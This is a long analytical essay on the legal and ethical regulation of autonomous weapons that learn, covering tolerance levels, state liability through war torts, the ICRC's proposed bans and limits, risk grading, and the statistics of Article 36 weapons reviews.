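Simpson and Müller question whether somebody must be to blame for every wrongful death. They start with the example of a bridge, which an engineer must build to a required standard, an inspector must check, and drivers must use within its weight limit. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-ton lorry over a bridge with a five-ton limit, that person is to blame. But if it collapses after rain expected once in 300 years, and it was reasonable not to build for such rain, the deaths may be nobody's fault.

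Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability the tolerance level. For some products, a single case cannot show whether the level has been met. If a malaria drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in at most 1 patient in 1,000, one patient who hallucinates does not show that the drug exceeded the limit. They apply the same reasoning to weapons. Public authorities would set the permitted failure rate and license weapons after testing, engineers would have to meet the rate, and commanders would have to stay within the licensed conditions of use. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone complied, some civilians might still die without anyone being at fault.

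Simpson and Müller set two conditions so that armies cannot choose whatever rate suits them. The risk of unjust death that a force with autonomous weapons poses to civilians on the other side must be lower than the risk from an all-human force. It must also be as low as is technically feasible.

The first condition answers the objection that an army would be protecting its soldiers at the expense of foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller compare ways of reducing a danger to 20 million people, the first two of which come from the philosopher James Lenman:

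| Policy | Risk of death per person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but makes a million people five times worse off than if nobody had acted. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that using autonomous weapons resembles G as long as civilians face less risk with the weapons (r2) than before (r1), even though the army's own soldiers avoid the danger altogether.

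The moral argument is persuasive, but the rates are hard to measure. Because r1 and r2 describe whole military operations, counting errors per attack is not enough. If a drone makes half as many errors per attack as a human crew, but is so cheap that the army attacks three times as often, the danger to civilians rises by half. The failure rate also varies with conditions, even between videos from the same war, so a single licensed rate would mean little. The human baseline is also uncertain, and Bo considers the usual comparison between human and machine accuracy flawed.

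Sparrow's example of surrendering soldiers shows another weakness in Simpson and Müller's standard. They define the tolerance level by harm to non-combatants and, for simplicity, treat combatants as having no complaint about being killed. But the law of war protects soldiers who have surrendered. A weapon could kill fewer civilians than a human force does and still fail to recognise a surrender, so the standard needs a separate test for that.

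In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) endorses a similar legal test, proposed by Alan Schuller, under which a learning weapon needs no further human control while it operates if it is reasonably predictable that it will comply with the law. Hua would also have developers program such weapons to make compliance as likely as possible, for instance by minimising civilian harm. Someone would then have to write civilian harm into a formula, with the usual risk of reward misspecification.

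Matthias would say that none of this identifies who is responsible for a particular death. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, but think the policy can still be justified to the people it endangers. Their slogan is "Regulate; don't ban", but their conditions would forbid a lot. For example, a swarm that keeps learning while it operates over a city should not get a licence unless someone can show that it is safer for civilians than human soldiers.

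### Making the state pay

A reliability standard does not compensate the families of people killed by a weapon that met it. Crootof proposes to compensate them through "war torts", serious violations of the law of war for which a state is liable. A tort is a civil wrong, such as a careless injury, that leads to compensation instead of punishment. For autonomous weapons, liability would be strict, meaning that claimants would have to show that a state's weapon caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless.

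Domestic law often imposes strict liability on lawful activities that stay dangerous no matter how careful people are. Crootof gives two main reasons for extending it to autonomous weapons. The first is that it would be nearly impossible to prove which programmer or officer made a mistake. The second is that states would have no financial reason to use the weapons less often if they could escape liability by taking reasonable care. Having to pay for every violation would give them a reason to reconsider both how and how much they use the weapons.

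Her main precedent is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American warship *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. According to Crootof, the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the aircraft as a fighter, and the crew approved the shot despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, but it never admitted fault. Crootof infers that states may be more willing to pay than to accept moral blame.

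Limiting liability to violations of the law of war could leave some victims' families without compensation. Much of that law judges attackers by what they could reasonably expect, so an unforeseeable error by a well-tested weapon may not be a violation. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) addresses the wider problem that no entity is liable for lawful but unintended harm. A rule for learning weapons would need to cover such harm too, because the debate arose over deaths that nobody could foresee.

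Claimants would also need a court. Crootof notes that in 2016 only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, and that China, France, Russia and the United States did not. She suggests a specialised tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims. States have so far preferred general principles. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the parties to the CCW have affirmed human responsibility and a responsible chain of command, but these affirmations do not give the families of those killed a legal claim.

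Proving whose weapon it was may be the hardest part of holding a state responsible. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) extends Crootof's diagnosis to cyber operations, where attributing an attack to a state is a separate problem. Drones can also be hard to attribute when both sides build them from similar commercial parts. The state that launched a weapon usually has the best evidence, so strict liability would work better if courts could presume responsibility when a state fails to produce its records. Armed groups would still mostly escape liability, which is a serious omission if, as *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests, the main threat comes from asymmetric conflicts and non-state users.

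Strict liability also makes states pay for harm without forbidding the conduct that caused it. The Iran Air settlement came to about $213,000 for each person killed, less than the cost of a modern air-to-air missile. A rich state could treat such payments as a routine expense, so some weapons and uses would still need to be banned.

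## The Red Cross proposal to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose behavior users cannot foresee. It also wants states to limit how armed forces use the autonomous weapons that remain lawful, and those limits may matter more in practice than the ban.

### From the 2021 position to the 2026 working paper

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree limits on autonomous weapons, but left open whether these should be set by treaty. In May 2021 it called for binding rules. It recommended banning autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained", banning those that target people, and restricting the rest. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, welcomed this mixture of bans and restrictions as a sign of emerging consensus on the structure of the rules.

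The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, contains a version closer to treaty language. It would ban developing, stockpiling, transferring or using an autonomous weapon unless a human user can do both of the following:

- understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function, and in particular what will trigger it to apply force;
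- predict and limit the weapon's effects, as IHL requires.

The new wording is stricter than it looks. The 2021 version required users to be able to explain the weapon's effects, and the 2024 version also requires them to be able to explain how it functions. Naval officers who have tested a deep neural network thoroughly over open sea might predict the weapon's effects well but still be unable to explain why the network labels one shape a warship and another a trawler.

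The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, gives the full legal reasoning. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from August, supports the draft then under discussion in Geneva. That draft bans the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack users cannot anticipate and limit. It moves explainability out of the ban and into a separate paragraph of requirements. The ICRC accepted this change and asked for two main additions, neither of which concerns learning: a ban on targeting people and a restriction on the kinds of object that autonomous weapons may attack. In November the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to American and Russian opposition.

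### The legal argument

The ICRC's reasoning runs from a very old rule to a conclusion about learning in use:

1. IHL bans weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects as the law requires. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, which people can carry out with otherwise lawful weapons.
2. People have to obey these rules, and a weapon cannot do it for them. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must judge beforehand whether the attack is lawful, because the weapon then selects targets without further human intervention.
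3. The user does not know which object will trigger a strike. The judgement must therefore cover every strike the weapon might make, throughout its area and period of operation, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.
4. To make this judgement, the user must know what could trigger the weapon and with what effects. Using it without that knowledge is "tantamount to blind firing".
5. Opaque software can deprive the user of this knowledge, as well as the lawyers who review the weapon.
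6. If that is true of the weapon's normal or expected uses, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. If it is true only in the circumstances of a particular attack, that attack is indiscriminate.
7. Learning in use makes the problem worse, because the weapon's functioning can change after an attack has begun. Such a weapon is likely to be indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins at activation, but acknowledges disagreement about this. Some would say that the attack begins when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC's view fits better with a law that requires people to judge, because no person makes a judgement when the weapon selects a target.

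The ICRC's claim that users of opaque software cannot foresee a weapon's effects is harder to defend. An officer who cannot explain how target-recognition software works may still know from thousands of trials that it rarely confuses warships with trawlers. Gunners, too, know only roughly where their shells will fall. In discussing swarms, the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate effects from this kind of statistical knowledge. It does not explain why such knowledge is good enough for artillery but not for software.

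A better argument against learning in use is that if a weapon's parameters change after its trials, those trials measured a different system. The scatter of shells has physical causes that stay fairly constant, so past firings are good evidence about future ones. This objection does not apply to a frozen model, although distribution shift can still make its test results misleading. It also does not apply to every kind of learning in use. A drone might adapt its steering to a damaged propeller while its target recogniser stays frozen, and the ICRC is concerned with changes that affect the use of force.

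The ICRC is inconsistent about frozen models. Its legal analysis singles out weapons whose functioning changes during an attack, but its closing recommendations list weapons that "incorporate machine learning" among those likely to be unpredictable. In a 2024 speech, its president said that "opaque machine learning algorithms" must not control force in armed conflict. Taken literally, that would rule out a frozen recogniser that a navy switches on for ten minutes at sea. The ICRC's legal argument better supports the narrower position, which covers only weapons whose functioning changes during an attack.

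### Limits on targets, time, area and strikes

The ICRC proposes several limits, applied together, on autonomous weapons that the ban would not cover. Armed forces could use these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only for a limited time, in a limited area and for a limited number of strikes. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. If that is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

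The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack only targets that the law classes as military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, as a hotel does while troops are staying in it, and they can become civilian again between a weapon's launch and its strike. Military objectives by nature are also easier to recognise. A merchant ship is unlikely to match the signature of an enemy submarine, but a weapon searching for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

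*Operationalising human control*, published by Grounded Curiosity and written by ICRC legal adviser Emily Defina, distinguishes limits on the weapon from controls on its surroundings, such as keeping civilians out of the area. Either can make a weapon more predictable without changing its software.

Suppose a drone uses target-recognition software that no longer learns. The software mistakes 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks in tests, and 5 per cent in unfamiliar conditions. An army could send the drone over a town for four hours with ten munitions, or over a nearly deserted valley for 20 minutes with one.

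| | Town, four hours | Valley, 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles in view | 300 | 5 |
| Expected mistakes at 2% | 6 | 0.1 |
| Expected mistakes at 5% | 15 | 0.25 |
| Most vehicles it could wrongly strike | 10 | 1 |

Nobody understands the software any better in the valley than in the town, but uncertainty about its error rate matters less there. If the commander doesn't know whether the rate is 2 or 5 per cent, the expected number of mistakes could be 6 or 15 in the town, while in the valley the two rates differ by only 0.15 expected mistakes. The chance of at least one mistake in the valley is still high, between 10 and 23 per cent if mistakes are independent. That is a good reason to insist that no civilians be present at all, because the drone cannot mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank when none is in view, whatever its error rate.

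A time limit also restricts how much a weapon that learns in use can change before someone checks it. The limit is a weaker safeguard for such a weapon, because a single update could change what it attacks.

The ICRC points out that most existing autonomous weapons already operate within limits like these, so the proposal would mainly restrict future uses. The effect on armed forces could be large. An army whose enemy travels in pickup trucks would need a person to choose each target, and the enemy would have another reason to use civilian vehicles. The ICRC also gives no figures for its limits on duration, geographical scope and scale. Earlier treaties show that states can agree on numbers. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is designed to detect and engage a single target object and can destroy or deactivate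 itself.

### A standard without a number

The ICRC's proposed ban depends on whether a weapon's effects are "sufficiently" predictable. Blanchard and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle because predictability is a matter of degree. Two armies could test the same drone, find the same error rate and disagree about whether it meets the standard. Later wording is also open to such disagreement. The ICRC's 2024 text refers to a "reasonable degree of certainty", and the draft it supported in 2026 requires the selection of targets to be "adequately" predictable. In March 2026 the campaign group Stop Killer Robots objected to the word "significant" in one paragraph of the Geneva text because it could encourage permissive interpretations, but it supported another paragraph with a similarly imprecise term, which required users to understand effects "adequately".

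Other rules in the law of war also use vague words. Commanders must apply the rule against "excessive" civilian harm, for example, even though it doesn't say how much is excessive. The ICRC also ties the required certainty to a purpose, since users must know enough to direct the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects. In its fairly clear example of failure, a user activates a weapon without knowing what, if anything, could trigger it besides enemy vehicles, and an officer can usually tell whether they know that.

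The CCW has set numerical standards before. Its amended protocol on landmines requires that no more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and that no more than one in 1,000 still function after 120 days. Testers can check this by counting mines. A numerical standard for recognisers would also have to specify the test conditions, because their error rates vary so much with conditions.

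Without further guidance, the ban would therefore settle only extreme cases. For weapons between the extremes, applying a limit of 20 minutes or one strike is much easier than judging whether a weapon is predictable enough.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC accepts that some unpredictable autonomous weapons are already illegal under the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. It argues that a new treaty is still needed because states disagree about which ones are illegal, and a treaty would give developers and commanders a common interpretation.

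It also argues that states have often gone beyond the general rules when a particular weapon worried them. They restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. The next year, most of them decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines. States also prohibited certain exploding bullets in 1868, and later blinding lasers, before armies had fielded either. The ICRC regards such early bans as the most successful, partly because no army has to give up a weapon it already relies on.

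This argument is weakening for autonomous weapons in general, if reports of Russian drones choosing their own targets are right. It remains strong for weapons that learn in use, because there is little sign that anyone has fielded them yet.

How much a treaty would add to existing law depends on its wording. A ban on weapons whose effects users cannot limit "as required by IHL" mostly repeats IHL. The ICRC seems to recognise this, since it requested its 2026 additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" existing law. Its 2024 version adds more, because IHL has no express rule that users must be able to explain how a weapon functions. A state that considers existing law sufficient therefore has a good case against the weaker version, but to oppose the 2024 version it would have to argue that weapons their users cannot explain should be allowed.

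### The comparison with human soldiers

Soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, disobey orders and misread what they see, and nobody proposes to ban them for it.

The ICRC has also answered the claim that autonomous weapons will comply with the law better than people do. It argues that comparing humans with machines is a mistake, because people wage war in both cases. It would instead ask whether people cause more harm with weapons that strike targets they chose or with weapons that strike targets nobody specifically chose. The ICRC maintains that autonomy makes every existing difficulty worse, because the user knows less about the eventual target.

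The ICRC's comparison is the right one, but it does not settle whether to ban these weapons. Suppose a tired pilot strikes the wrong vehicle in 8 per cent of attacks, and an autonomous drone does so in 4 per cent. The officer who launches the drone knows less about the particular vehicle it will hit, yet civilians are safer if the number of attacks stays the same. The evidence on target recognition is mixed, so it is unclear whether real weapons achieve this.

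The objection about soldiers has a different weakness. The law imposes duties on soldiers themselves, and they can refuse an unlawful order or hold fire when an attack would be lawful but cruel. Their commander can question them and correct a misunderstanding. A weapon has no duties, so the law requires its user to control its effects. We tolerate some unpredictability in soldiers partly because they can also respond to unforeseen events, such as an unusual gesture of surrender. The ICRC gives the example of a man laying down his weapon and raising his hands, which might produce sensor data much like that of a man about to shoulder a weapon and fire.

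### Whether the rule should mention learning

Weapons that don't learn, such as landmines, can still be dangerously unpredictable, and rule-based systems have also caused fatal accidents. Some machine-learning models that are frozen after training behave very consistently in the conditions they were built for. This suggests that a rule should address what weapons do, regardless of how developers made them.

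The ICRC mostly agrees. It calls its approach to weapons "effects-based" and defines autonomous weapons without reference to any particular technology so that the rules will not become outdated. Under its proposal, learning is a reason to suspect that a weapon is unpredictable, but the ban does not depend on whether the weapon learns. The requirement to explain how a weapon functions fits this approach less well, since it could rule out a weapon whose effects are well understood.

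A rule that ignored learning would be flawed in practice, however, because earlier tests become much less useful once a weapon's parameters change. States could keep a technology-neutral ban and still require new tests whenever learning alters how a weapon selects targets. A weapon should not be learning when nobody can test the changes before its next strike.

### Hua on control through predictability

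Hua disagrees with the ICRC about human supervision, arguing that a weapon that processes far more data than its operator might make better decisions, so letting a person override it could lead to more deaths. Hua therefore rejects a standard proposed by the lawyer Peter Margulies, under which weapons would prompt human review in risky settings and people could intervene at any time.

Hua imagines a learning weapon that plans to strike target X, which would cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor finds the choice strange and picks target Y, which looks more obviously lawful. Hua writes that Y would cause fewer than ten casualties, but this must be a slip, because the example supports the argument only if Y causes more. Hua calls the tendency to overrule a good but surprising decision "reverse automation bias", and recommends testing each weapon with different operators as well as in different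 terrain and weather. This is sensible whatever one thinks of overrides, because the operator's reactions affect how the whole system behaves.

The example assumes that the weapon is right, but the supervisor cannot know that. A brilliant choice and a failure caused by distribution shift can look the same to the supervisor. Hua's main evidence for brilliant choices is AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered the board game Go by playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program's developers could check that strange moves worked. Nobody can replay an air strike to find out how many people a strike on the other target would have killed.

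Hua's legal standard is that a weapon's compliance with IHL must be reasonably predictable, which is closer to the ICRC's standard than this disagreement suggests. Users do not have to predict each action. If only enemy warships are within reach, for instance, an officer may be confident that any strike will be lawful without knowing which ship the weapon will hit. The ICRC could accept much of this, but it also demands an explanation and supervision.

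Many of the weapons Hua writes about, which keep learning, seem unlikely to meet the standard, because someone would have to show that every version the weapon might turn into would also comply. Hua thinks that human control may be most meaningful during design and testing, whereas Defina argues that people's input at those stages cannot replace control during an attack. Defina's argument is stronger for a weapon that changes after testing.

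### Grading weapons by risk

Blanchard and colleagues would assess predictability together with everything else that makes a weapon dangerous. They adapt a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science. An assessor begins with four determinants of risk:

- **Hazard** covers the features of the weapon that could cause harm, such as its autonomy, its ability to adapt, its explosive payload and its range.
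- **Exposure** is who and what it could reach, including civilians, friendly troops and power stations.
- **Vulnerability** is what makes them easy to harm. Some civilians cannot leave the area, for example, and some soldiers lack training with the weapon.
- **Response** means measures that reduce harm, such as geographical limits, remote deactivation, audits and liability rules.

These factors can add up, amplify one another or set off a chain of events, as when one malfunction leads to several unintended strikes. The assessor also considers outside pressures, such as politicians who want a weapon deployed before it has been fully tested, and the risks of regulation itself, which might block a weapon that would have spared civilians.

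The assessor then estimates how severe the harm could be and how likely it is, and reads off a grade. Blanchard and colleagues offer this matrix as an illustration:

| Severity | 0–20% likely | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
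| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

The matrix is far too lenient for weapons because it grades a 19 per cent chance of serious harm as negligible. A usable version would need much finer divisions at the low end and would have to state whether the percentages refer to one flight or a whole campaign.

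The next step, which is the most useful for learning systems, is to rate the evidence behind each probability as strong, medium or weak. The assessor treats a low probability based on weak evidence like a higher one based on strong evidence. Suppose tests put the chance of serious harm from a drone at 15 per cent, which the matrix grades as negligible. If the drone has since learned from new data, those tests are weak evidence about its current behaviour. The assessor therefore moves the drone one column to the right, which changes the grade to high. The method accounts for learning in use without a special rule. Limits on time and area, which are part of the response, lower the grade.

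Grades of this kind could help to supply the threshold that the word "sufficiently" lacks. States might ban weapons in the extreme category and restrict those graded high. But first, Blanchard and colleagues say, they would have to decide how much risk they are willing to accept. For this they borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which in simplified notation is

W = (I × a) / (C × b).

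I is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and C is how important it is to satisfy the competing interest, such as national security. The numbers a and b are the general weights of the principle and the interest. A high W favours protecting the principle. If I is 4, C is 2 and the weights are equal, W is 2. If a defence ministry persuades everyone that C is 8, W falls to 0.5, which favours the weapon.

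Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign real values because any numbers could seem arbitrary and states have not agreed on the level of risk. A formula that treats distinction as one interest among others could also weaken IHL's ban on attacks directed at civilians, even if states used it only to decide which weapons to permit. IHL requires attackers to weigh incidental civilian harm against military advantage, but it never allows them to direct an attack at civilians, however great the advantage.

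Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of governments, armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations to settle these values, but admit it is hard to define the community the forum would represent. The ICRC's limits are cruder but avoid this problem, because states can agree to a 20-minute limit without first agreeing on how much to value national security.

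## Legal review of a weapon that keeps changing

Whatever standard states agree on, existing law leaves each state to decide whether the weapons it wants meet it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, obliges its parties to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". They must do this while studying, developing or buying the weapon, before anyone uses it. But a weapon that learns may have changed by the time the review is finished.

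### Who reviews weapons and who sees the results

The duty binds only the parties to the protocol, which numbered 174 in 2015. The United States is not a party, although it was reviewing its weapons before the protocol existed. The Lieber Institute notes that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind every state. It adds that a similar duty may follow from each state's commitment not to use unlawful weapons.

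Most parties seem to ignore the rule. *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found only 12 to 15 states with a known review mechanism. That count is old, and some states may review weapons without announcing it.

The protocol does not prescribe a review procedure, and no outside body checks states' reviews. Sweden has had an independent review delegation since 1974, three years before the protocol. As of 2015, it reviewed two or three weapons a year, and anyone could request its unclassified decisions. Germany's reviewers sit inside the defence ministry, which decides case by case who may see their findings. Both bodies only give advice and cannot block a purchase. States usually keep individual reviews secret, and Boulanin expects the code of autonomous weapons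 to stay highly classified.

### An ordinary review

Suppose an army wants to buy a new anti-tank shell. The reviewer collects the manufacturer's documents, the army's plan for using the shell, and test reports, preferably independent ones. The legal assessment then has three steps, which Boulanin takes from the ICRC's guide:

1. Does a treaty or customary rule already ban or restrict this kind of weapon? A shell filled with poison gas would fail here.
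2. If no specific rule applies, does the shell break a general one? It must not cause unnecessary suffering, strike soldiers and civilians without distinction, or do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.
3. If no rule settles the matter, would the shell offend "the principles of humanity" or "the dictates of public conscience"? This test, the Martens clause, dates from 1899, and lawyers disagree about whether it can make a weapon unlawful on its own.

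The reviewer considers only the shell's normal or expected use, because people can misuse almost any weapon. If the shell scatters fragments widely, the reviewer might approve it only for open country, and the army would write that restriction into its rules of engagement. The army can then go years without reviewing the shell again, because later shells from the same factory will behave much like the ones tested, and a gunner will decide what to aim at.

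### The same review for a learning drone

Now suppose the army wants a drone that uses a trained recogniser to search an area for tanks and attacks the ones it finds. The first step of the review is still easy, but the second covers more because the drone selects its own targets. The reviewer has to ask whether a commander could use it in line with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which reviewers normally leave to the commander to apply. According to *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sanders and Copeland, 2020), this involves establishing how much people contribute to each targeting decision, what standard of compliance the machine must reach, and how to make sure it keeps reaching it.

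The first difficulty is defining normal use. For the shell, it means firing at armoured vehicles from a certain range. The drone's behaviour also depends on the season, the light, the viewing angle and what local civilians drive. A reviewer who approves it for "armoured vehicles in open country" has not accounted for snow. Adding snow to the list of conditions helps, but nobody knows every condition that affects a deep neural network, so no reviewer can tell when the list is complete.

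Legal review also sets no minimum accuracy that a weapon must reach. Boulanin asks whether identifying the correct target 80 per cent of the time would be enough, and answers that it depends on the target, the weapon's effects and the surroundings. Courts and armed forces expect a human attacker to have a "reasonable belief" or "reasonable certainty" that a target is lawful, but there is no agreed way to convert either phrase into an error rate.

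The ICRC holds that reviewers must be able to understand, predict and explain an autonomous weapon before they can approve it. If the weapon uses an opaque recogniser, reviewers have to rely mostly on test results. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, also for SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) point out that mathematical methods of verifying reliability are hard to apply to machine learning. Engineers therefore rely on simulations and trials, which show only part of how a system performs and fails.

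### How many tests a reviewer needs

Suppose the reviewer picks a pass mark anyway: the drone must attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the civilian vehicles it encounters. Let p be the true failure rate. If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A careful reviewer looks for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of happening:

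(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the 3/n rule of thumb:

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, the 3,000 clean tests it requires are a minimum, because every failure raises the number:

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
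| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

Even a good weapon may not pass quickly. A drone that fails once in 2,000 encounters, half as often as the standard allows, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure.

A test range that manages 20 flights a day would need 150 days to complete 3,000. A computer can run a recogniser on thousands of recorded images in minutes. But the formula applies only to independent tests, and 3,000 frames from ten flights may provide little more evidence than ten tests, which, even without a failure, would only rule out failure rates above 26 per cent.

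Distribution shift weakens the result further. Suppose the testers flew only in summer, and one in ten wartime encounters happens in snow, where the drone fails 5 per cent of the time. Even if the summer rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, the overall rate could be

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

almost six times the limit. The tests were accurate about summer. A reviewer who wanted the same assurance for each combination of five terrains, four seasons, and day or night would need 40 sets of tests, or 120,000 clean results.

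An enemy who adapts undermines the calculation more than the weather does, because the calculation treats failures as accidents scattered among ordinary encounters. Once the enemy finds a disguise that works, it can use it on every vehicle. In the tyre exercise the Lieber Institute describes, the recogniser only missed tanks, which breaks no law. The legal danger is that a recogniser retrained to detect tanks covered in tyres might also start to mistake lorries carrying tyres for tanks.

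Retraining can change every parameter, and the 3,000 clean tests were run on the old version. They still have some value, because a lightly retrained model usually resembles its predecessor and testers can run the new version on the old images. But an improvement in one setting can hide a loss in another. In one case, extra training made detectors better on aerial images and worse on images taken from the ground.

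Repeated testing brings a less obvious problem. Suppose developers try 20 versions, each of which fails exactly once in 1,000 encounters and so falls just short of the standard. Each has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run through luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version gets through is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

A reviewer who sees only the successful run may approve a weapon that should have failed review. The reviewer therefore needs both the record of failed attempts and test images that the developers have never used.

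Militaries have little time for any of this during a war. At 20 flights a day, they can test a weekly update 140 times, enough to show a failure rate below about 2 per cent. The Lieber Institute expects that some updates will have to reach the field within hours.

### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 applies to new weapons. Countries that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change could matter legally, but they have no common test for when it does. The ICRC requires a new review whenever machine learning changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. Under US Army policy, as the Lieber Institute explains it, a legal opinion lapses when soldiers substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

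The tyre update changes which objects the drone selects, so the ICRC would require a new review. It is unclear whether the Army's rule would require one, because the drone is still intended to destroy tanks and its effect on a tank is the same. The Lieber Institute article says the Army should decide when retraining calls for a new review, but it does not propose an answer.

Another idea is to distinguish learning a better method from learning a new behaviour. A drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank is pursuing the same goal more efficiently, so it would need no new review unless the risk to civilians rose. Similarly, the lawyer William Boothby would let a weapon learn to recognise civilians more reliably, but not loosen limits that its makers set to keep it within the law.

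The distinction is sensible, but applying it requires testing first, because nobody can tell from the parameters whether an update has raised the risk to civilians. A workable trigger for legal review would rely on observable changes. Any retraining of the recogniser would require a full rerun of the recorded tests, and lawyers would review the update if results worsened for any kind of civilian object, or if the army added a new type of target or a new region. Regulators of medical software already approve some kinds of change in advance. A similar scheme for weapons would let most updates through quickly, though it would miss errors in conditions that the test images do not cover.

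### Reviews that continue after deployment

Boulanin recommended in 2015 that reviews start as early as possible, continue until armed forces field and use the weapon, and leave a written record so that nobody overlooks the restrictions. Several lawyers have since gone further, proposing to certify a learning weapon for a limited set of situations, monitor it in operation and reassess it regularly. The campaign group Article 36 suggests automatic continuing reviews, and a further review whenever new evidence of harm appears. Its suggestion draws on work with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic on other regulatory regimes.

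Requiring a new review when a weapon causes harm is worthwhile, but it works only if someone investigates, and by then people may be dead. Reviews after deployment also fit poorly with a rule meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them. If a weapon learns in use and lawyers examine it monthly, armed forces may use it for weeks in a form that nobody has approved. To avoid this, each review would have to cover everything the weapon might learn before the next one. For most tasks, that is feasible only if engineers tightly restrict what the weapon can learn.

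Learning can also multiply the number of tests needed. If 500 drones learn separately, they become 500 different weapons, and testing each one 3,000 times takes 1.5 million tests. SIPRI's *Article 36 Reviews* (2017) discusses systems that would report their own changes, so that users could tell when a new review might be due. These reports would help, but they would not show whether the changed weapon was still lawful.

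Forbidding weapons to learn while in use removes these problems and would probably reduce military effectiveness only modestly. Developers can still collect recordings from all 500 drones, retrain one model and send the same tested version to every unit. A drone cut off by jamming for weeks would miss these updates, which is a real loss. The ban also does not speed up the review of each new version.

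The Lieber Institute article focuses on the speed of legal review. It calls the Army's central review office a single point of failure that cannot keep up with innovation at the front, and it suggests three options. Legal advisers in individual units could carry out preliminary reviews, headquarters could approve a basic system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review its modifications, or a fast-track board could review weapons with AI helping to sort the cases.

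These changes would shorten the wait for a lawyer. But with a learning weapon, gathering the evidence is often what takes longest, and a brigade's lawyer has less access to engineers than headquarters does. That lawyer also advises a commander who may want to use the drone that evening. Letting theatre lawyers approve modifications seems reasonable if headquarters has already set the tests that every update must pass.

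Approving a weapon only for stated conditions is the best way to limit the number of tests required. Boulanin proposes restricting how long the weapon operates, where, and against which types of target. A drone approved for one kind of terrain in summer daylight needs 3,000 clean tests, while approval for all 40 combinations of conditions needs 120,000. The operator has to notice when the approved conditions no longer hold, which is easy with snow but much harder with a new kind of camouflage. Approvals should therefore also expire, perhaps after a month, and immediately if the enemy is seen using new camouflage.

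### Reviews in practice, 2025 and 2026

Procurement is moving away from the fixed product that Article 36 reviewers are used to. Goussac and Boulanin describe contracts in which a supplier provides software with continuous updates, and note that existing testing and certification methods are designed for a finished product.

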